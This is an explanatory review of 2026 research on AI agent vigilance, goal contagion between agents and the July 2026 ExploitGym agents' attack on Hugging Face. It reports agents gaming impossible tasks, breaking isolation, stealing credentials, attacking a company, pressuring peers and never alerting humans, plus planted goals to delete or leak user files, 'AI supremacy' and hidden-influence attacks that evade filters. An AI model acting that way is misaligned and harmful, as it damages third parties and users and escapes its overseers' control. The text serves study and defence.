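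A model could point out the problem and still give an estimate close to the analyst's. In one retention trial, the analyst claimed 49 percent, while the other sources averaged about 82. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that his interval was suspicious and that "something seems off", but it then settled on 52 to 55 percent, more than four-fifths of the way from the other sources' average to his figure.

Telling models to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. A checklist naming the exact flaws made some models more sceptical of flawed statistics, but also of valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which slightly overstates GPT-5.4's response. With the checklist, the weight it gave a lone analyst fell from 0.48 to 0.26 when his statistics were impossible, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 when they were valid. Real users can't write such a checklist, though, because they would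 have to know the flaws beforehand.

### A user who insists

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured how seven models responded both to users who were right and to users who were wrong, because a model that never changes its answer resists manipulation but also can't be corrected. They chose questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong, using the same words in both cases.

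They borrowed a measure from research on perception:

d′ = z(share of right users it gives in to) − z(share of wrong users it gives in to)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent about −1. A model that gives in to 84 percent of users who are right and 50 percent of users who are wrong has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model that gives in to 50 percent and 16 percent. The second model gives in less often, but it is no better at telling right users from wrong ones.

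The two GPT-6 Luna models did best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to wrong users at most a quarter of the time. Three small Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, gave in at least 96 percent of the time, whether the user was right or wrong. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this, because a neutral request to double-check made it abandon only 4 percent of its correct answers.

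Stronger wording did little more to persuade the models, and the GPT-6 models gave in less often to more forceful statements. Citing a textbook was more effective, making five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling users who were right from those who were wrong. This is surprising because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real ones should have become better at telling the users apart.

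Basta and colleagues also told three models to change an answer only if re-checking or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of conceding to wrong users fell from 97 to 11 percent, but its rate of conceding to right users also fell, from 99 to 38 percent. GPT-6 Luna and the smallest Ministral became no better at telling right users from wrong ones.

In a separate test the models worked as customer-support agents. They could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that the user had passed verification, so they didn't have to judge anyone's honesty. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without that confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98 percent of the legitimate requests. The smallest Ministral broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the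 user claimed authority. With verified users, another Ministral falsely said in a fifth of cases that it had changed the address.

### An adviser with a hidden aim

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where following bad advice would do damage. It used three environments based on real scams, malware and software flaws. In the first, the agent followed links between websites to find a safe download of a pirated video game. In the second, it had to find the best deal among listings for the same item and avoid a scam. In the third, it chose among four proposed code changes, only one of which fixed a security hole without causing other problems.

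Another model, GPT-5, sent the agent suggestions. GPT-5 was given the correct choice and secret instructions either to help the agent make that choice or to steer the agent away from it. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. Six models were tested as the agent, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Environment | Tasks | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With honest advice |
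|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Online shopping | 10 | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Code changes | 10 | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Without advice, the models averaged success rates between 67 and 74 percent. Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and honest advice raised it by 19.9. Models that did well on their own were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

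The task sets were small. Opus 4.8's fall from 75 percent to zero on the web tasks, for example, was a difference of three tasks out of four. Average scores fell for all six models and in all three environments, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the differences between individual models are not reliable.

As with human listeners, an agent that takes advice this readily can still benefit if most advisers are honest. With these gains and losses, it comes out ahead on average when more than 67 percent of them are, which is reasonable to expect among colleagues but not on a website full of malware.

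Robinson and colleagues then asked the agents to rate the action the adviser recommended, from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.47 and honest ones +0.54. The agents could mostly tell that the bad advice was bad, yet they failed more than two-thirds of the tasks when they received it. The ratings are averages, so agents may have followed the advice most often in the cases where they misjudged it.

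A program the researchers built around the model gives better evidence that the model had usable knowledge. The program queries the model in separate sessions for three things: what the adviser recommends, how good that action is, and what the model would do without advice. It leaves the adviser's arguments out of the session that rates the action. The program keeps a trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. After one piece of advice with rating v, the score is 0.5 + v²/4 if v is positive and 0.5 − v²/4 if it is negative. The program follows the advice only if the score exceeds a threshold.

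With a threshold of 0.5, the program follows a single piece of advice only if the model rated it above zero. In online shopping, this raised success from 22 to 58 percent when the advice was malicious and kept it at 93 percent when the advice was honest. In the code tasks, success rose from 41 to 55 percent with malicious advice and reached 100 percent with honest advice. In these two settings, the models' own ratings were good enough to prevent many of the failures without reducing success with honest advice. The method failed in web navigation, where models rated even the correct next link close to zero and success with honest advice fell to 33 percent.

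Robinson and colleagues preferred a stricter threshold, equal to the model's success rate without advice. At a threshold of 0.7, a single piece of advice has to be rated above 0.89. Agents using the stricter threshold succeeded on average 67 percent of the time with malicious advice and 74 percent with honest advice, both close to the 71 percent they achieved without advice. The program protects agents largely by making them ignore their adviser. Agents that were only warned that suggestions might be manipulative succeeded 49 percent of the time with malicious advice and 76 percent with honest advice.

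### What training teaches about trust

Developers train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, and then to be helpful, follow instructions and refuse to do harm. Each of these goals can raise or lower the model's vigilance.

Developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind they prefer. This encourages models to accept corrections, but people also prefer answers that say they are right. Robinson and colleagues suspect that such training produced the naive trust they observed. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without this method.

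Following instructions protects an agent when the instruction is a good rule, as in the customer-support test, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to a stranger's message that reads like an instruction. This is because the agent receives the message in the same context as its user's request and has to work out whose instructions to follow.

Training models to refuse harmful tasks helps only when they can recognise the harm. Some models declined certain tasks, and Grok 4.5 would look for the pirated game only when the researchers presented the task as a game. A scam listing or a subtly flawed code change looks like ordinary work, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse. An adviser could also exploit this caution by calling the correct choice dangerous.

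The text models are trained on also shapes what they trust. Pradhan and Goley point out that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so models learn that statistics accompany good sources but get little practice in spotting impossible statistics. In the models they examined, later training for reasoning made the models better at recognizing unsuitable methods but didn't teach them to check the numbers.

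### Detecting and acting are separate abilities

A model can recognise a bad message and still act on it, so the two abilities need separate tests. Two studies of models' internal workings suggest different reasons for this gap. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether a statistic was valid. The classifiers worked when the model saw the claim alone but performed close to chance when it combined four sources, which suggests the model had not checked the statistic at all.

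Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found that three openly available models could still prefer an action they had judged forbidden. The researchers could read information about the violation from a model's internal activity while it chose. But when they altered that activity to push the verdict strongly towards "block", the preference for the action shifted less than 11 percent as much as when they pushed directly on the choice. The study measured preferences between listed options in a simulated workspace, not harmful actions carried out by an agent.

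If the model never checked the message, asking it to do so separately can help, as the rating sessions did in Robinson and colleagues' program. If the model judged the message correctly but ignored its own judgment, more self-criticism may change little, and the surrounding program has to block the action. Blocking protects an agent only from messages it can recognise as bad. Opus 4.8 rated malicious advice at only −0.17 on average, so a program that relied on its ratings would probably let a good deal of bad advice through.

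## Experiments on goals spreading from agent to agent, 2024–2026

The first attacks that spread between AI agents relied on the messages and images the agents stored, rather than on persuasion. In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described a worm for AI email assistants that keep old messages in a searchable store. The store saved a malicious email word for word. When an assistant searched the store for help with a reply, it retrieved the malicious email, and its reply carried the text to the next user's assistant. The same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues reported that a single doctored image could spread through up to a million simulated agents, because each agent kept the images it received and sent them on in later conversations.

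Goal contagion differs from these attacks in that the agents, not the architecture, do the copying. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured it in a small team and in a long chain of brief meetings.

### A team of six and a chain of meetings

The team's six agents shared a coding project. One had a planted goal in its starting instructions and could only send private messages. The other five took coding tasks from a queue, and every agent had 30 turns. At the end, the researchers warned the five that a context wipe was coming and gave them one more turn to write down whatever mattered to them. Another model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the planted idea, counted as adoption.

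This rule excludes agents that only played along in conversation. It can also miss an agent that adopts the goal but doesn't write it down. This is a likely problem with DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to record one of the harmless goals in its memory.

The chain stood in for a large network of strangers. Two agents with separate computers met and took ten turns each, during which they could exchange messages. The program then wiped their contexts, so a goal survived only if an agent had saved it in a file. Each agent could edit its own instruction file, an arrangement borrowed from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. An agent generally counted as a convert if its files contained the goal and directions likely to make it spread the goal after its next start. Converts then met fresh agents.

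Because the number of converts could grow exponentially, the researchers fixed the number of meetings at each step and divided them among the newest converts. If 10 of 20 meetings produce a convert, each of those 10 converts gets two meetings in the next step. The share of meetings that produce a convert is an estimate of a × s in the spread formula, the chance that one contact produces a new convert.

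In both settings, the researchers had tried many messages and kept those that spread best, so their rates are for strong messages sent to agents that mostly had no warning.

### Which goals spread, and in which models

The team experiments used two harmless causes, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of one country and of AI over humans. The harmless causes spread more easily. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy in some trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted it completely. All six models except DeepSeek adopted AI welfare.

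Agents that adopted a new goal often changed what they were working on. In one team of Haiku 4.5 agents, the coders began designing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted AI supremacy dropped their tasks and wrote scripts to preserve the goal. They also discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who had not adopted it, sometimes without prompting from the agent that first spread it. More serious actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials, agents sent commands to the system that manages the cloud machine they were running on.

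The researchers also planted five specific goals in the chain. Four spread through both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents: creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked the user's files, deleting files from the user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. The fifth, leaking the user's secrets, never spread among Haiku agents despite repeated attempts, but it spread to some extent among Gemini agents.

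Haiku 4.5 rejected every openly harmful ideology but passed along an instruction to delete a user's files, which the message presented as useful maintenance. As with scam listings and flawed code changes, training a model to refuse harm protects it only when it recognises the harm. Some agents read the installation script first and did not run it, but they still stored the goal.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also immune to the planted actions. Even the starting agent, which had the goal in its instruction file, refused and deleted it, then warned the agent it was supposed to convert. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant. Both models objected to being asked to spread something, whatever it was. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, which shows that resistance did not simply increase with ability. GPT-5.4 had rejected the goal of AI supremacy in the coding team, so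 a model that resists one goal may still spread another.

### How a message changes on the way

A message that passes from agent to agent can keep spreading after it has lost its original point. Researchers followed ideologies through chains of ten consecutive meetings and asked the converts questions to test whether they still held the planted view. In several chains, the number of new converts stayed steady while the ideology faded.

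One message initially praised American dominance but ended up expressing concern for the type of computer the agents were running on. Another lost its position on the rights of AI systems and kept only the invitation to treat the next agent kindly. A third, about AI supremacy, came to include waiting for humans to set the goals.

Two things caused this drift. Agents restated the message in their own words, usually in a form more acceptable to them. They also tended to add it to their existing instructions, which told them to be helpful and careful with the user's data, instead of replacing those instructions. This may be a form of content vigilance, since the agents kept the parts that fitted their existing instructions. If so, it changed the goal but didn't stop it from spreading.

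The planted actions drifted less, because agents mostly copied them word for word. When the researchers extended these chains to 20 meetings, some altered versions survived, and a few of those converted agents more often than the original had. Nobody designed these improvements. They emerged through a process similar to natural selection, as versions that spread poorly died out. The researchers had wiped all other files between meetings to make the changes easier to trace, so the experiment provides little evidence of how fast this would happen among working agents.

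### Refusals, and messages nobody sent

A goal can fail to spread because the recipient rejects it or because an agent that has adopted it never mentions it. Papadopoulos and colleagues distinguished between these causes for the planted actions.

| Sender | Share of converts | Converted the other agent | Sender failed to pass the goal on | Recipient did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | | 61% | 1% | 38% |
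| Convert with the goal in its instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Convert with the goal only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Converts succeeded in an average of 50 percent of their meetings (0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 = 0.50). About 28 percent of meetings failed because the convert didn't pass the goal on, and about 21 percent because the recipient didn't adopt it, so recipients' vigilance accounts for less than half of the failures. When converts did pass the goal on, about 70 percent of recipients adopted it.

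At a success rate of 50.4 percent, before rounding, a convert needs an average of 1.98 contacts to convert one other agent. Two contacts per session are therefore just enough to sustain the spread, with each convert producing R = 1.01 new ones. At that rate, 100 converts would grow to only about 109 after ten rounds. With five contacts per session, R is 2.5, and they would grow to about a million in a large enough network. A convert can also spread its contacts over several sessions, because the goal stays in its files until someone removes it.

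Storing the goal in the instruction file made a large difference, since an agent has to open any other file itself and decide that the note in it still matters. If every convert had stored the goal only in ordinary files and spread it at the 17 percent rate, each would have needed about six contacts to convert one other agent, on average. This may overstate the benefit of locking the instruction file, because agents that kept the goal out of it may have been less convinced to begin with.

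### Idle agents, suspicious agents and a warning

The researchers then varied the instructions and tasks of the agents receiving the planted actions. Agents were easiest to convert when their instruction file was empty and they had nothing to do. Giving them a detailed personality, such as a pirate or a Zen master, did not protect them. Coding tasks did help, mainly by distracting agents that had already adopted the goal. When an agent resumed with a half-finished program, it often went back to coding and did not mention the goal. In the spread formula, work lowered s, the chance of passing the goal on, but had little effect on a, the chance of accepting it.

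A short note telling agents that they were on a social network substantially lowered the rate of conversion, even though the messages were the same. Several agents now showed source vigilance, remarking that they couldn't verify who was writing to them. By default, the agents seem to have treated an unknown agent more like a colleague.

A one-paragraph warning in the instruction file worked best. It warned agents that some other agents carried self-spreading goals, and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the planted actions spread among agents with this warning, and some of these agents even persuaded the convert to delete the goal from its file.

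Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried more than 150 messages on Haiku 4.5 to find one that could get past the warning, but none spread beyond the first recipient. The warning has an advantage over a general call for scepticism because it tells agents to look for a request to pass the message on. Messages without a clear request soon stop spreading, so almost every successful message contains one. A subtler message, or one that gets the model to ignore its instructions altogether, might still succeed.

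Such a rule may also stop useful messages, for example when one agent asks the next to install a security update and tell the others. Pierre Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found in 2025 that defences against spreading instructions can make a team of agents cooperate less well.

### Moltbook, simulated and real

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had tens of thousands of active agents at its peak. If planted goals spread easily, one would expect to see it there, because many of the agents ran on OpenClaw and could edit their own instruction files.

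Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of the site and let six agents fill it with posts. A new agent then read the site with the planted message at the top. If it adopted the goal, the researchers wiped its context, moved the clock forward two hours and let it write posts. A few messages converted the first reader, but none of the converts' posts converted another agent, even when the goal was harmless and the next agent's instruction file was empty. The converts mixed the message with philosophical musings from the site, and the readers were already suspicious of posts by strangers.

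Only one kind of message did better, and it relied on ordinary malware. If an agent ran the installation script, the script overwrote the agent's instruction file with the planted goal. The resulting posts got about 60 percent of Gemini 3 Flash agents to run the script, about 5 percent of GPT-5.4 agents and no Haiku agents. The test covered a single step. Agents still had to be persuaded to run the script, but software did the copying, as it did in the email worm of 2024.

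For the real site, the researchers collected 1.4 million posts published up to 18 March 2026 and removed half of them as spam for a cryptocurrency token. They searched the rest for telltale phrases and had a model judge the results, which left about 2,000 posts in which some 400 authors tried to spread something. In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts. The most prominent campaign came from seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals. Some other agents did what these accounts asked, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven did.

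R was therefore well below 1, and the campaign reached agents directly, with little help from converts. Activity around a mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, but some of it may have come from the agents' human owners, who had found the idea amusing.

The search could find only open attempts to spread a goal, so it would have missed an idea that agents picked up and repeated without asking anyone to pass it on. Still, posting constantly was an easier way to reach many agents on Moltbook than relying on agents to pass a message to each other.

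### Influence that no reader can see

A warning against messages that ask to be passed on doesn't help if the messages look innocent. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) exploited the fact that a language model may associate a particular three-digit number with something unrelated, such as lions. Researchers do not fully understand where these associations come from. The team told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to share its enthusiasm, and the conversation then passed from one agent to the next.

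Afterwards the researchers asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times, and averaged the results over 20 such conversations. All six agents named the animal linked to the number more often than they had before, although they had never seen it mentioned. The researchers had discarded the conversations, under 1 percent, in which an agent mentioned it. The effect weakened with each step from agent to agent, and the rate fell towards that of an agent that had not taken part. Conversations about randomly chosen numbers also changed the answers, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have exaggerated the effect.

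Neither kind of vigilance can help a recipient here, because the message makes no claim to check and the agents further down the line don't know they are influencing anyone. Paraphrasing the message doesn't remove the influence, and a filter for harmful content finds none. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, open persuasion between agents is currently easy to counter, but hidden influence like this would be much harder to filter or monitor.

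The danger is mostly hypothetical so far, because the agents ran on small models from 2024 and a preference for lions is harmless. But Weckbecker and colleagues also report that some numbers could make later agents less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaced "viral misalignment" in the title with "subliminal biases", a phrase that suits the animal results better. The association differs between models, so a team that mixes models from several developers should be harder to influence this way.

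### Players who grow less agreeable

Agents may also change without anyone planting a goal or a number. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone betrays. The players could talk before each decision. Before and after the game, the researchers gave one player questionnaires about its character, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each trait. They ran more than 3,500 games in all.

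That player always had neutral instructions to compete. Its opponents either had the same instructions, or one was told to value the others' well-being and the other was told to win by any means, including lying. The table gives the change in percentage points for two traits. Machiavellianism is a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends.

| Model | Agreeableness, neutral opponents | Agreeableness, mixed opponents | Machiavellianism, neutral opponents | Machiavellianism, mixed opponents |
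|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 (possibly chance) | +36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek became less agreeable even among neutral players, so the competition itself must have caused part of the change. The additional change with mixed opponents is better evidence of the malicious player's influence. The type of opponents made little difference to the other two models, and Qwen became less Machiavellian in both conditions.

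Reminding the models of their instructions before every turn often made matters worse. With these reminders, Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points. Chang and colleagues think this was because the instructions leave out most of a model's good habits. A simpler explanation is that the instructions began by telling the model it was a competitive game player, and the reminders repeated this. When the researchers also reminded the models of traits they had shown before the game, Llama's agreeableness fell by only 6 points and DeepSeek's did not fall at all.

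These results do not demonstrate goal contagion. Chang and colleagues measured answers to questionnaires and did not test whether a player that had become more ruthless then changed other agents. The games also did not change the models' weights, so a fresh context should restore the original character.

### When most of the others disagree

Adding connections to a network gives a goal more ways to spread, but it also lets agents hear from more agents who don't share it. Experiments have given conflicting results about which effect is stronger. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) reports that a bias planted in one agent affected the others less when every agent was connected to every other. The bias had the most influence when the biased agent was at the centre of a star, where all the others hear from it. It generally faded along a chain.

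*Contagion Networks* (2026) also found that preferences faded along a chain, but it found the opposite result when all the agents were connected. In a group of three agents, no agent passed on its preferences to another at full strength. If each passes on 70 percent, the second agent in a chain gets 70 percent of the original preference and the third gets 49 percent. If all three are connected, each influences two others, and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 is above the threshold, so preferences can reinforce each other. The measured value was about 1.4, and the predicted cascade occurred. The experiment had three agents and only a handful of runs, so it is weak evidence about larger groups.

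In a large group, what matters is how strongly agents follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step the program picked one agent at random, told it what all the others thought and asked for its own opinion. The agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all the choices:

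P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β × (m + h)]}

P is the chance that the agent picks the first opinion. That opinion's lead, m, runs from −1 (everyone is against it) through 0 (an even split) to 1. The model's own preference for it is h, and β is how strongly the model conforms. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 2, and 90 percent of the group is currently against the opinion that the model prefers, which makes m = −0.8.

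| The model's own preference (h) | Picks the preferred opinion in an evenly split group | Picks it when 90% are against it | What happens to the 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 6% | It shrinks |
| 0.5 | 88% | 23% | It grows until it is the majority |

In the first row, the group keeps an opinion that most of its members would not have chosen if the group had been evenly split. This was possible for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs in Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent in Gemini and 30 percent in ChatGPT. Gemma agents that started out favouring fossil fuels always came back to renewable energy. They normally chose to classify people by gender identity rather than biological sex, but when a large enough majority started out favouring biological sex, the group kept that view.

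A temporary majority could have the same effect. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. The group kept its new opinion afterward on the gender question, but on energy even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers attribute the danger to small numbers of hostile agents, but the 35 made up more than 40 percent of the enlarged group.

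They also use the word "misaligned" for any group that settles on an opinion its members would not otherwise prefer. People disagree about which opinion is right on the gender question, so the word doesn't imply harm there. Unlike Asch's students, who could see the lines for themselves, these agents had only their own preference and the majority's opinion to go on, which makes conformity easier and perhaps more reasonable.

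The spread formula assumes a fixed acceptance rate, but conformity raises that rate as more agents adopt the goal. A goal that could never spread from one agent can therefore persist once most agents hold it, and converting a single agent back will not eliminate it.

### Adding recovery to the model

The spread formula also has no place for agents that change their minds. In September 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, added recovery. The researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, wanted to explain how so many OpenAI agents could have joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In the simplest version of their model:

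R = (λ ÷ γ) × q

Here λ is how many contacts an affected agent passes its plan to per hour, γ is the rate at which affected agents recover or someone stops them, and q is the chance that a contact adopts the plan. Dividing λ by γ gives the number of contacts an agent makes before it recovers, which corresponds to k × s in the earlier formula. Suppose an affected agent passes its plan to two others an hour, and 40 percent of them adopt it. If agents recover after an hour on average, R is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the plan dies out. If recovery takes three hours, R is 2.4. Catching affected agents faster can therefore stop the spread even if recipients remain just as easy to convince.

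The model has separate rates for how often agents think of a harmful plan and how often they follow someone else's. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this difference with 20 simulated office and technical tasks. An agent got an ordinary task, a direct request to do something forbidden, or another agent's unfinished work with the forbidden action as the next step. In the last case, its only new instruction was to continue.

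| Model | Did harm on ordinary tasks | After a direct request | After taking over harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, with weakened refusals | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

All four models did more harm when continuing another agent's work than when asked directly, though the difference for Qwen was a single task. An agent may assume its predecessor's plan was already approved, or it may tend to finish half-done work. How far the plan had got also mattered. DeepSeek did no harm when the handover broke off before the forbidden action was fully prepared, but it mostly stalled or ran out of time rather than recovering.

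Each model tried each task only once per condition, so the percentages are rough. The experiment can't show that agents rarely start such plans by themselves, because even zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The harmful work was also artificial. A model with weakened refusals wrote it, and the researchers inserted it into the recipient's history as the recipient's own earlier work, which is a stronger influence than a message from a stranger.

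Goals also need a route to spread between agents, and the people running a system may not know one exists. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined public software for testing AI agents and found that one widely used program put supposedly separate agents on the same network. Data placed in one agent's environment could be read from another's until the researchers switched off the network connection.

Wu and colleagues state that they did not observe an outbreak. They opened the route and supplied the harmful plans themselves, and no agent in their experiments passed a plan on to a third agent. They also did not measure how quickly affected agents recover, so nobody can yet calculate R for a real system from their results.

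## How hundreds of agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

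In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. Both organisations study risks from advanced AI.

The attack began with tasks that could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face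 would show how this scorer worked.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. The agents were not gullible by Mercier's definition, because their belief was a sensible inference from a published paper. The belief was also hard to correct, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed.

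### How many joined

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launched in the ExploitGym runs | tens of thousands | under 4% |
| Used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | over 90% |

The last figure describes a selected group. Agents usually found the board because they had an impossible task and were already trying to cheat. Like the residents of Jonestown, the 533 agents remained after earlier steps had filtered out most of the others. Some may also have joined the attack only briefly.

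Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent that day.

### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

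| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Reset the target software | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

The investigators write that agents joined partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". But only 21 of the 100 gave this as a reason, while nearly all wanted something that might help with their own task. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and an agent may not write down an attitude it brings to everything. Elsewhere in the transcripts, agents routinely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, which is better evidence of helpfulness.

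Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another conceded that the attack went beyond its task but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators looked for this awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so there is no reliable figure for how common it was.

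None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. The reasons they gave for not doing so included that reporting was not their task and that they saw no way to do it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that agents instead sometimes asked one another what was allowed.

### Refusals and partial restraint

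The investigators describe one agent that refused outright to join. It concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it decided to stay away from what it judged to be malicious activity. Up to a tenth of the 533 agents did not join quickly, but they did not necessarily all refuse, as some agents on the board just kept working on their own tasks.

Other agents took part in the attack but held back from some actions. One had a stolen key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. It did neither, on ethical grounds, but kept using its stolen credentials.

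Another agent discovered that it could send email from a hacked account and considered politely asking a dataset's owner for access. It first asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". A peer vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The peer that objected appears to be the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into its servers.

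### What the recruiters asked for

Some agents recruited others, but the pressure that Wijk and colleagues document was to run risky experiments, not to join the attack. One agent coordinated much of the work on the board and sent hundreds of assignments. It told some agents to find others with little computing budget left and persuade them to run tests that would probably ruin their own task but might show the other agents how the scoring worked.

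One recruit, KAM1196A, promised to run such a test and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A had nothing to lose, because it had already seen its flag and the scorer would disqualify it anyway. The recruiter added that the result would save hundreds of others and asked KAM1196A to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It apparently did so, though the investigators could not confirm this.

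A second recruit had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance of success. Other agents urged it to sacrifice itself, and it concluded that its prospects were probably near zero already. By contrast, the agent that had first proposed one type of experiment judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit, and dropped out.

The recruiters therefore had the most success with agents that thought they had little left to lose, as the vigilance school would expect. That belief was false, because the scorer the agents feared did not exist. Neither recruit could check whether the scorer existed, and the recruiters also believed it did.

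Agents were quite careful about whether a technique worked and who had posted it, but doubts about whether they should use it seldom changed what they did. When one agent predicted from very little data when the machines would next restart, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one then trusted a signature without verifying it.

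### Contagion, common cause or deference

These events could be goal contagion, in which messages changed what agents pursued. The jump from 20 to over 90 percent followed a post on the board, which supports this. One agent wrote that the break-in was more important than its current project and switched. But it was trying to fool the scorer both before and after the switch, so the message gave it a new method rather than a new goal. The recruits who gave up their own tasks are better evidence of contagion, because nothing in their original instructions told them to sacrifice themselves for other agents, though there were far fewer of them than attackers.

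We also can't tell from the number of attackers whether the attack passed the spread threshold, because a single post on the board could reach every reader.

A second possibility is that near-identical agents with similar broken tasks did the same thing without influencing each other, just as people all open umbrellas when it rains. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, during a period when agents in training already had an unintended message board. In May, an agent that needed a missing file had searched Hugging Face with a user's exposed credential, apparently without prompting from another agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months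 beforehand.

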